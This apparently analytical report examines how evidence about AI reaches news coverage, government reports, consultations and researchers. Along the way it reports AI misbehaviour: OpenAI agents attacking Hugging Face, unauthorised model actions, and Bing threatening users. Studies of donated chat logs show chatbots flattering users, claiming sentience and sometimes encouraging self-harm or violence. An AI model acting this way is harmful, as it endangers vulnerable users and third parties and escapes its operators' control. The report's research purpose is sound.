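Wilfley and colleagues therefore also read the articles. Most references to ethics were brief, and the article with the most references announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text. The researchers see signs of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation. The evidence for a change in vocabulary is clearer than the evidence for a motive, and all of it comes from one company. The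 researchers also didn't test whether reporters adopt OpenAI's terms, although a reporter who works from OpenAI's website will mostly find the company's concerns described as safety and risk.

### Coverage of one essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI is playing a growing role in building its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

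Some reports relied almost entirely on the essay. Devor's *Barron's* report, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, which the Indian newspaper *Mint* carried, quoted only Amodei and took Altman's views from a Bloomberg report. Devor did report that both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* quoted nobody outside Anthropic but drew on outside evidence, including the UK AI Security Institute's records of unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and a *Washington Post* report on militants in Yemen who used Claude while developing rocket guidance software.

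Other reports added reactions, many of them from people in the industry. On the day the essay appeared, Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quoted supportive posts by Altman and Musk. She also quoted Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic. Benton said companies were "underinvesting in safety". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects responses from technology leaders. In it, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports outside evaluators but warns against control by "a handful of entities". The article also notes that the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives.

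Altman, Musk and Nadella had all posted their reactions on X, so it is unclear from the reports whom reporters contacted, if anyone. Neither Devor nor Digital Trends quoted a user, a data worker or anyone whose job AI might replace. Such people had a connection to the story, since Amodei listed serious economic disruption among the risks and wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". These reports are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often the press as a whole left such people out.

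Some claims also spread without a second opinion. Amodei described a personal worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Singh and Devor both repeated this claim, but it still came only from Amodei, and Devor gave no estimate from anyone else.

Retelling can also introduce errors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the Hugging Face incident as an agent misbehaving in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when in fact OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the same article questions the industry's motives, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion.

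Five days after the essay, Karpf (2026) published a detailed criticism from outside the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but argued that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf noted in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

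Amodei's essay partly answers this objection because he calls on governments to require other leading companies to accept evaluators. But Anthropic's commitment was voluntary, so Karpf's point applies to the only step any company had promised to take. Karpf's argument required knowledge of regulation, not access to a model, so reporters could have asked a bank regulator about it on the first day.

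### Cautionary coverage and industry sources

One might expect reporters who rely so much on the industry to favour it in their coverage, and Nielsen's review of research offers some support for this. He cites a report that found "very few critical voices" in Canada's established media, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, and Nielsen also acknowledges sensational stories about killer robots.

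In *The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026), Piper and Pearman compared 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024, and 4,000 others that matched their search but were not mainly about AI. They used two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. The researchers counted words such as "risk", "safety" and "responsibility" as cautionary.

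Articles about AI in North American outlets were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those elsewhere. North American articles were also more negative in general. The models rated 33% of those about AI as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. For articles on other subjects, the figures were 41% in North America and 15% to 25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this difference in tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5 points. They conclude that North American caution about AI mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

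This explanation is less certain than the gap itself. For tone, the models rated how each story represented AI, even when the story was mainly about something else, so the ratings may be a poor measure of how negative North American news is in general. Adjusting for a negative view of AI could also remove some of the caution that the researchers were trying to explain.

The *New York Times* was one of the four North American newspapers in the study, and the study period includes the three months that Barakat examined. The same part of the press can therefore rely heavily on industry sources and publish cautionary coverage. One reason is that executives themselves warn about AI. An accurate summary of Amodei's September essay would probably count as cautionary, because the essay calls for safety and prudence.

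Reporters and editors can quote executives in order to criticise them. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei possibly "the most annoying CEO in the country". Industry sources also include competitors and former employees, who may have their own reasons to criticise a company. So a count of industry sources doesn't show whether coverage is favourable. A worried tone doesn't show that reporters consulted widely either, since an article can repeat an executive's warnings about rogue agents without mentioning the people who moderate training data.

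Evidence from other regions also shows that tone depends on more than the choice of sources. Nielsen describes a study comparing coverage in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022 that found debates about AI reflected national priorities, hopes and fears. In Piper and Pearman's data, outlets outside North America gave more attention to innovation and cooperation. The two Chinese outlets in the data were the *South China Morning Post* and the state-owned *China Daily*, so the results provide little evidence about the Chinese-language press. Piper and Pearman didn't count who was quoted in any region.

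Reactions to Amodei's essay also followed national interests. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The *Global Times* view differed from that of the American executives, but the newspaper is tied to a government that also has a stake in the race. News from more countries doesn't always add new perspectives. In South Africa, Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) presented the story through the heads of the world's largest AI companies, and the Indian reports by Singh and the *Indian Express* relied largely on the same few Americans.

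## Which evidence reaches government reports and consultations

Officials rarely have time to read all the system cards, incident records and research papers on a question, so they rely on expert syntheses, think tank reports and public comments that agencies request. The people who write these documents choose much of the evidence that officials see.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

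The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments. Countries at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the series. According to the UK government (2025), Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce it and will run the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home. The second edition came about in five steps:

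1. Bengio, as Chair, led a team of more than 30 writers. They came mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none appears in the report as an employee of a developer.
2. Outside specialists read early drafts.
3. An advisory panel read the combined draft. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations had nominated its members.
4. Senior academic advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations also commented.
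5. The writers and the Chair decided which comments to accept.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first edition, under which the Chair decides on the scope, the writers and the final wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Chair also has ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition.

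Bengio and colleagues describe the writing team as independent, with full discretion over the content. The procedure supports this, because companies and governments can comment on a draft but cannot veto any of it. The report makes no policy recommendations, which removes one reason to press for changes. Its advisers also disagree. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that machines will replace humans, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of such risks are meaningless. But independent writers can only summarise existing research, so they cannot report how a safeguard affects the people who moderate its training data if nobody has studied it.

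The reviewers are also a narrower group than the term "civil society" suggests. Most of the 30 organisations are think tanks, research institutes or policy groups, and none is a trade union. One, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry, and five others each employ one of the report's writers. The member list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows that the advisory panel consisted mainly of officials and academics in July 2025, although Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer. The United States had a nominee on that list but does not appear in the 2026 report.

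The report's scope may affect its evidence more than its wording does. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. After extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. They expect other bodies to cover the broader concerns, including a United Nations scientific panel that is due to report annually. This division of labour is sensible if officials also read the other bodies' work. However, outsiders supply much of the evidence on bias and privacy, so the narrower scope favours the questions developers know most about.

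*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised the first edition for not explaining how its writers chose the risks. Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for hazards in the whole system around a machine, including its operators and managers. He thinks the report treats safety too much as a property of the model. The 2026 edition names him as an informal reviewer, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, has published with him on system safety. An academic critic can therefore reach the report's writers, but a welfare claimant with the same complaint would probably need a researcher or an organisation to pass it on.

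### What the asterisks show

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated references". They define these as papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half of their authors at such a company. Readers can use the asterisks to count industry's share of the references.

Of the first 57 references, 33 (58%) have an asterisk. Nearly all of the 33 describe a particular model or product, such as GPT-5, for which the developer's own document is the obvious source. The share depends heavily on the subject. Among references 2 to 39, which are mostly about models and products, 31 of 38 have an asterisk, compared with 2 of 18 among references 40 to 57. None of references 50 to 57, which cover subjects such as data work, computing power and the filtering of training data, has one. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to the share in the rest of the list.

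The asterisk also misses some industry influence. University papers don't get one even when a company paid for them or when they reanalyse a developer's figures from a system card. The marking isn't fully consistent either. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has no asterisk, although Google researchers wrote most of it.

Some of the report's main findings depend on developers. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also cite companies' security analyses as evidence that malicious users and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. The companies were well placed to know these things, and both times they were reporting something unwelcome about their own products. A high share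 of industry references therefore doesn't mean a report is lenient towards industry.

### Evidence in public comments

Anyone can take part in a public consultation. Before an American federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence people cite in comments on AI. They chose 40 dockets (proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

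The researchers collected 13,698 comments but analysed only 2,664. They removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, including at least 8,327 from individuals. They also removed mass campaigns, in which many people send nearly the same text. In one example, an artist and a small-business owner, both in animation, complained in almost identical words that companies had trained AI on their work without consent or payment.

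Excluding short comments and form letters makes sense in a study of citations, because they probably contain few, but it also removes most of what ordinary people sent. Businesses are the largest group in the final collection, with 709 comments, or 27%. Those comments make up only 5% of everything the agencies received, although businesses may also have sent some of the discarded comments.

The researchers used a language model to find the citations, sorted them by type of source, and compared groups while holding comment length constant. The table shows how often each group cited each type, as a multiple of the rate for businesses.

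| Group | Websites | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | no clear difference | 8.2 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Government bodies | no clear difference | 5.6 | 3.4 | no clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | no clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

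Civil society groups cited every type of evidence roughly two to three times as often as businesses. This counts against the common worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in public comments alone. But trade associations often represent the same companies and cite far more law. A company can leave the legal argument to its association, so the figures for businesses may understate the evidence on their side.

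Preprints, papers that authors put online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research. No group cited them reliably more than another once the researchers accounted for differences between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and some of the others may have been too recent to have done so. Tran and colleagues also mention a study of AI policy documents, rather than comments, in which preprint citations rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

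Preprints are free to read and bring new findings to officials quickly, but officials have to judge them without reviewers' assessments. This matters more when commenters cite their own research. When businesses did so, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. However, the business figure rests on only 117 citations. Universities' own work also made up a larger share of the research they cited, at 40% compared with 16% for businesses.

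### Why more citations need not mean more influence

Tran and colleagues could not measure influence, partly because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation. They review earlier research, mostly on other subjects, in which early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later studies, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, did have disproportionate influence. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court.

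A comment can also be persuasive without citing anything. In one survey, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company can supply both from its own records without citing a source, so a count of citations would miss them, along with workers' first-hand accounts.

Industry can also reach officials through the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress, where Tran and colleagues think it has an enormous advantage over the other groups. Companies' research, which other researchers cite heavily, can reach officials through any of these channels. The docket doesn't include what lobbyists tell officials in private meetings, so nobody else can respond to it there.

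The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to policymakers, and businesses "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy. These labels are too strong for the evidence, because the researchers didn't record which policies the comments supported, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of sources in support of a single demand.

### Think tanks as carriers of research

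Officials also get research second-hand, from think tanks. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. They called a document science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication. The science-based documents that government bodies cited came most often from think tanks, ahead of other government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. The cited documents that were not science-based came mainly from other government bodies. Congress relied especially heavily on think tanks.

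Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Documents that cited science were less divided in this way.

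These figures cover all areas of policy and end before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show whom officials consult about AI today. A single scientific citation is also weak grounds for calling a document science-based. But if the pattern holds for AI, think tank staff often choose which papers officials hear about, and an official who reads only their summary may not notice that a finding came from a system card. Some think tanks also contribute to expert syntheses. The Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI both reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and each employs one of its writers.

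### The dispute over waiting for evidence

If companies influence which evidence exists, a demand for more evidence before governments act may favour those companies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue for this as follows:

1. The evidence on AI is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers prefer effects that are easy to measure, many have financial ties to industry, and as a group they don't resemble the people AI affects.
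2. Some risks produce no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful launches before the one in 1986 that ended in an explosion.
3. A high standard of proof therefore neglects harms that companies keep quiet about and harms that have never happened before. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.
4. Governments should therefore begin with rules that produce evidence.

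Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because companies otherwise have an incentive not to record dangers. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opponent in court.

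There is also a serious case for waiting. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act too early can lock in measures that don't work. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on disasters from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check it against. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. People have used such arguments against very different laws. California politicians objected to a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks because there was little evidence of mass casualties, while Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

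The main academic statement of this position is *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. They want governments to hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. They also call for more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harms after release.

Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the statement did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. A later version mentioned that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Policymakers should know about such ties, though the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

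Tran and colleagues see a contradiction in industry calling for evidence-based policy while giving little evidence in its comments. But most of the calls that Casper and colleagues quote come from politicians, academics and an investor, and the businesses that sent comments may never have called for evidence-based policy themselves.

Bommasani's group does not seem to have replied directly, but some of their later work answers parts of the criticism. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people have sometimes used the idea of evidence-based policy to justify doing nothing. They argue that policy should also help to produce evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce it faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the statement's co-author Fei-Fei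 Li helped to lead, counts predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harms. This largely answers the objection about *Challenger*, because a regulator who accepts simulations as evidence can act before a disaster happens.

In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani's group treats the first international report as a starting point for scientific consensus. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 edition. They still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts developers, but both want rules that produce more information.

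Like California's SB 53, such rules would mostly add documents that developers write. Nine of the fifteen goals that Casper and colleagues propose are documentation requirements, although one of the nine would have independent third parties assess risks. Another goal, protecting whistleblowers, could bring in evidence from employees. None of the fifteen is for governments to collect accounts from users, data workers or affected communities.

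## Gathering evidence from users and the wider public

Academics, pollsters and support groups collect much of the evidence from users. They ask users to donate chat records, gather reports from people who say a chatbot harmed them, and survey random samples of the public. Developers can also analyse the conversations logged on their own servers. These four methods reach different people, and only surveys and developers' logs can give a reasonable estimate of how common something is.

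### Data donation

In data donation, users hand over records of their own use, such as chat logs, with informed consent. This lets outsiders read conversations that otherwise only the user and the developer can see. A project usually goes through these steps:

1. Researchers recruit users through advertisements, paid panels or support groups.
2. Each user obtains a copy of their history. EU data protection law gives people a right of access to the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a website that guided 300 users through such a request. For Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, the researchers behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) built a browser extension that exports the logs.
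3. The user deletes anything they want to keep private. The extension ran on the user's own device, so users could do this before they shared anything.
4. The user consents and uploads the file, often along with answers to a survey.
5. People or language models code the messages.

Donated histories contain long exchanges that other collections mostly lack. Conversations from the 300 ChatGPT users averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2.6 million users. But donated histories take money and time to collect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants received a $75 gift card for about two weeks of chatting and an hour-long survey.

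Donors may also differ systematically from other users, which causes an error called selection bias. The 237 people who donated Character.AI logs had used chatbots for longer, told them more about themselves and were more often single than non-donors. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, and so were the most intensive users. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. This was possible only because they had also surveyed non-donors.

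People who donate their data are sometimes similar to those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compares 425 people who uploaded their history from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, with 342 who did not. The typical donor had 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the typical non-donor had 0.259. However, the researchers already had ChatGPT records for all 767 people, so the comparison excludes anyone who had refused to share those.

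People's willingness to donate chatbot conversations probably depends on what the records contain. In a Swiss experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 participants donated a conversation they had just had with the researchers' chatbot. Neither a label explaining how the data would be used nor a detailed consent menu changed that rate. Only 55% of the companion-app users described below agreed to donate, and their records could include months of private conversation.

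### Two studies of donated conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as the chatbot presenting itself as sentient, and had a Google language model apply them. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time.

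More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, a broad category that ranges from flattery to summarising what the user had said. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of them. The paper gives both 33% and 17% for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. The 17% may be an error, since it matches the share for discouraging violence.

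About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and all 19 users treated the chatbot as a person. Some invented rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One kept pasting the same text into new conversations to maintain the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues cannot tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to send them. All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of them. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

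*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection of conversations from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. An earlier team had surveyed 303 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, and 167 of them agreed to donate conversations. Of these, 37 sent only screenshots, which left 130 users. Nguyen and colleagues then removed 41 transcripts that contained only role-play, because a line spoken in character doesn't show how the user feels. The final analysis covers 114 transcripts from 110 users, 36% of the people surveyed.

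The role-play rule is sensible but could hide some harm. One person in Moore and colleagues' study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

Three to five coders read each transcript. In 63% of transcripts, they found at least one behaviour that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a real companion or letting it decide whether a feeling was justified. These behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' turns, and five transcripts accounted for 61% of those turns. Coders found harm connected with the user's relationship with the chatbot in 10.5% of transcripts, most often negative emotions or dependency.

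The transcripts show how an ordinary reply can hurt someone. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. Another user's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. That reply would probably pass an automated safety test, but it reminded her that she could not afford a therapist.

The codes for overreliance describe what users do, so the study provides less evidence about how often chatbots behave badly. Many of the histories were also too short to show a slow change in someone's life. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, the median history covered 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours.

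### Collected reports of harm

Reports of harm are easier to collect than chat logs. An organisation can put a form on its website for people to describe what happened to them or to someone close to them. These forms focus on the person, unlike developers' flaw-reporting channels, which focus mainly on the model.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts that the Human Line Project received between August 2025 and February 2026. The project removed identifying details and passed 237 responses to the researchers. They discarded 52, including duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 185. A pair of clinicians rated each account, and another clinician settled any disagreements.

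The raters found signs of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, the chatbot encouraged harm in 21 and challenged the person's beliefs in 3. The last number is hard to interpret because people writing a short account of a disaster may not mention the times the chatbot disagreed with them.

Forty-two accounts described intensive use, meaning use for most waking hours or in repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. Loss of insight, in which people no longer recognise that their beliefs may be part of an illness, was also common. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot. In 39 accounts the person went into hospital, in 31 they lost a job, and in 4 they died by suicide.

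People who had used the chatbot themselves wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. The two groups describe different problems. Isolation appears in 84% of second-hand accounts and 31% of first-hand ones, and loss of insight appears in 60% and 22% respectively. People in the middle of a delusion may not notice it, and relatives may be more likely to report severe cases. Some differences come from the form. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of first-hand accounts and 9% of second-hand ones, but the form for second-hand accounts had no question about earlier diagnoses.

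Such reports are useful as early warnings. Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made it too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with the update causing harm, but Morrin and colleagues point out that chatbot use was also growing.

The reports and the 19 chat logs are not fully independent evidence, because both teams relied on the Human Line Project, whose chief executive is one of Morrin's co-authors, and some people may appear in both studies. Both papers also disclose ties to OpenAI. Moore's team received a gift and free use of the company's models, and Morrin and one co-author have OpenAI funding for other research. Both papers nevertheless report serious problems with the company's products.

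### Why volunteers cannot show how common a harm is

Suppose that a chatbot harms 2% of its 100,000 users. Researchers invite all of them to a study, and half of the harmed users respond but only a tenth of the others do. The respondents are then 1,000 harmed users and 9,800 others, so harmed users make up 9.3% of respondents, more than four times their true share.

In general, if *p* is the true share of harmed users, *r*₁ their response rate and *r*₀ the response rate of everyone else, the share of harmed people among respondents is:

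*q* = *p* *r*₁ / (*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀)

Increasing the sample from 100,000 users to a million would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 9.3%, which is wrong.

Researchers see *q* and want to know *p*. Rearranging the formula shows that they also need *k*, the ratio of the two response rates (*r*₁ / *r*₀):

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

The same 9.3% among respondents can therefore come from very different populations.

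| How often harmed users respond, compared with others (*k*) | True share of harmed users (*p*) |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 17% |
| Equally often | 9.3% |
| 5 times as often | 2% |
| 20 times as often | 0.5% |

*k* could be above or below 1. People whom a chatbot has harmed have a reason to respond, but some are ashamed, too ill to take part, or dead. The problem is most extreme in the studies by Moore and colleagues and Morrin and colleagues, which asked only for people with harm to report, so *r*₀ is zero and *q* is 100% whatever *p* is. Neither team claims to measure prevalence. The companion-app data collection began with a survey about attachment rather than a call for victims, but the 10.5% of transcripts with harm still depends on who chose to donate.

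If researchers know the response rates, they can correct the result by weighting each respondent by 1 divided by their group's response rate. In the example, each harmed respondent would count for 2 people and each of the others for 10, which gives 2,000 harmed users out of 100,000, the correct 2%. But to calculate these rates, the researchers would need to know the total number of harmed users, which is what the survey is meant to estimate.

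Researchers weight responses by characteristics whose population totals they know, such as age. If people under 30 are 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of their responses counts double. This removes the bias only if the people who respond resemble the people of the same age who don't. Suppose that a chatbot harms 2% of users in every age group, and that harmed users are five times as likely to respond as other users. About 9.3% of respondents in each group will then have been harmed, so the estimate will still be 9.3% after weighting by age.

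### Representative surveys

Pollsters reduce this problem by choosing people at random instead of waiting for volunteers. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the American public with people who work on or study AI.

To survey the public, Pew Research Center used a standing panel. It recruits members by writing to random addresses from a postal list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and it picks the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. In August 2024 it invited 5,961 members to this survey, and 5,410 (91%) took part. It paid them between $5 and $15 each, so the payments alone could have totaled about $27,000 to $81,000.

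The 91% response rate leaves out everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. The rate including them was 3%. Pew weights its results to match known figures for gender, race, education, party affiliation and other characteristics, so the sample resembles the population in those respects. The margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, not the possibility that people who join panels think differently about AI from similar people who don't.

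Experts are harder to sample because nobody has a complete list of them. Pew collected the names of 8,377 authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, found email addresses for 7,933 and received 1,013 completed surveys, a response rate of about 13%. It could not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, so the expert figures describe only the people who answered.

| | Public | Experts |
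|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

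A report that relied only on experts would be much more optimistic than the public about jobs and personal benefits, but its conclusions about inaccurate information and control would be similar. Experts are sometimes the more pessimistic group. For instance, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, but experts may know more about self-driving vehicles.

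The answers also depend on which experts a pollster reaches. Pew Research Center found that 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The difference on this question was smaller between experts in companies (63%) and those in universities (55%). But 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of the company experts. Too few Black or Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately.

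Public opinion has changed since then. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who were more concerned than excited was 52%, the same as in 2023, but this average hides opposite changes in the two parties. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that concern fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats.

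Surveys are better at measuring opinions than rare experiences. If a harm affects one adult in a thousand, a sample of 5,410 will include about five people it has affected. If 1% of the others tick the wrong box, they will add about 54 false reports. Wording and timing also affect the results. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship, while Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which 4% use chatbots for companionship.

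Pew's survey missed some of the people most at risk. It covered only adults who don't live in institutions, so it left out long-stay hospital patients and everyone under 18. At least 13 of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed concerned minors.

### Developers' usage logs

A developer can avoid non-response because it already holds its users' conversations. It can draw a random sample, have a language model sort them into categories, and publish the totals. The sample can be large enough to pick up rare problems. ChatGPT has about 900 million users a week, according to OpenAI figures that Morrin and colleagues cite. If a problem affected one user in 10,000, that would be 90,000 people, and a random sample of a million users would include about a hundred of them.

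Anthropic has published an estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek things like emotional support, advice or companionship. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of mental health problems such as suicidal intentions. Moore and colleagues summarise both estimates.

Outsiders can judge whether the categories in such a study make sense, but they cannot repeat the count without the logs. Errors in the sorting can be large. In Moore and colleagues' study, the language model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and found that only 82 did. Without that check, the published count would have been 62% too high. The researchers checked only messages the model had marked, so the check doesn't show how many the model missed, for example because a user wrote about suicide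 in euphemisms.

Such errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the messages that show some behaviour and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. If a fifth of all messages show the behaviour, 82% of the marked messages will be correct. If only 1% show it, 15% of the marked messages will be correct. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models could detect 12 of their 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily in a test where one message in five contained the behaviour. They warn that the results don't carry over to ordinary use, where such behaviour is much rarer.

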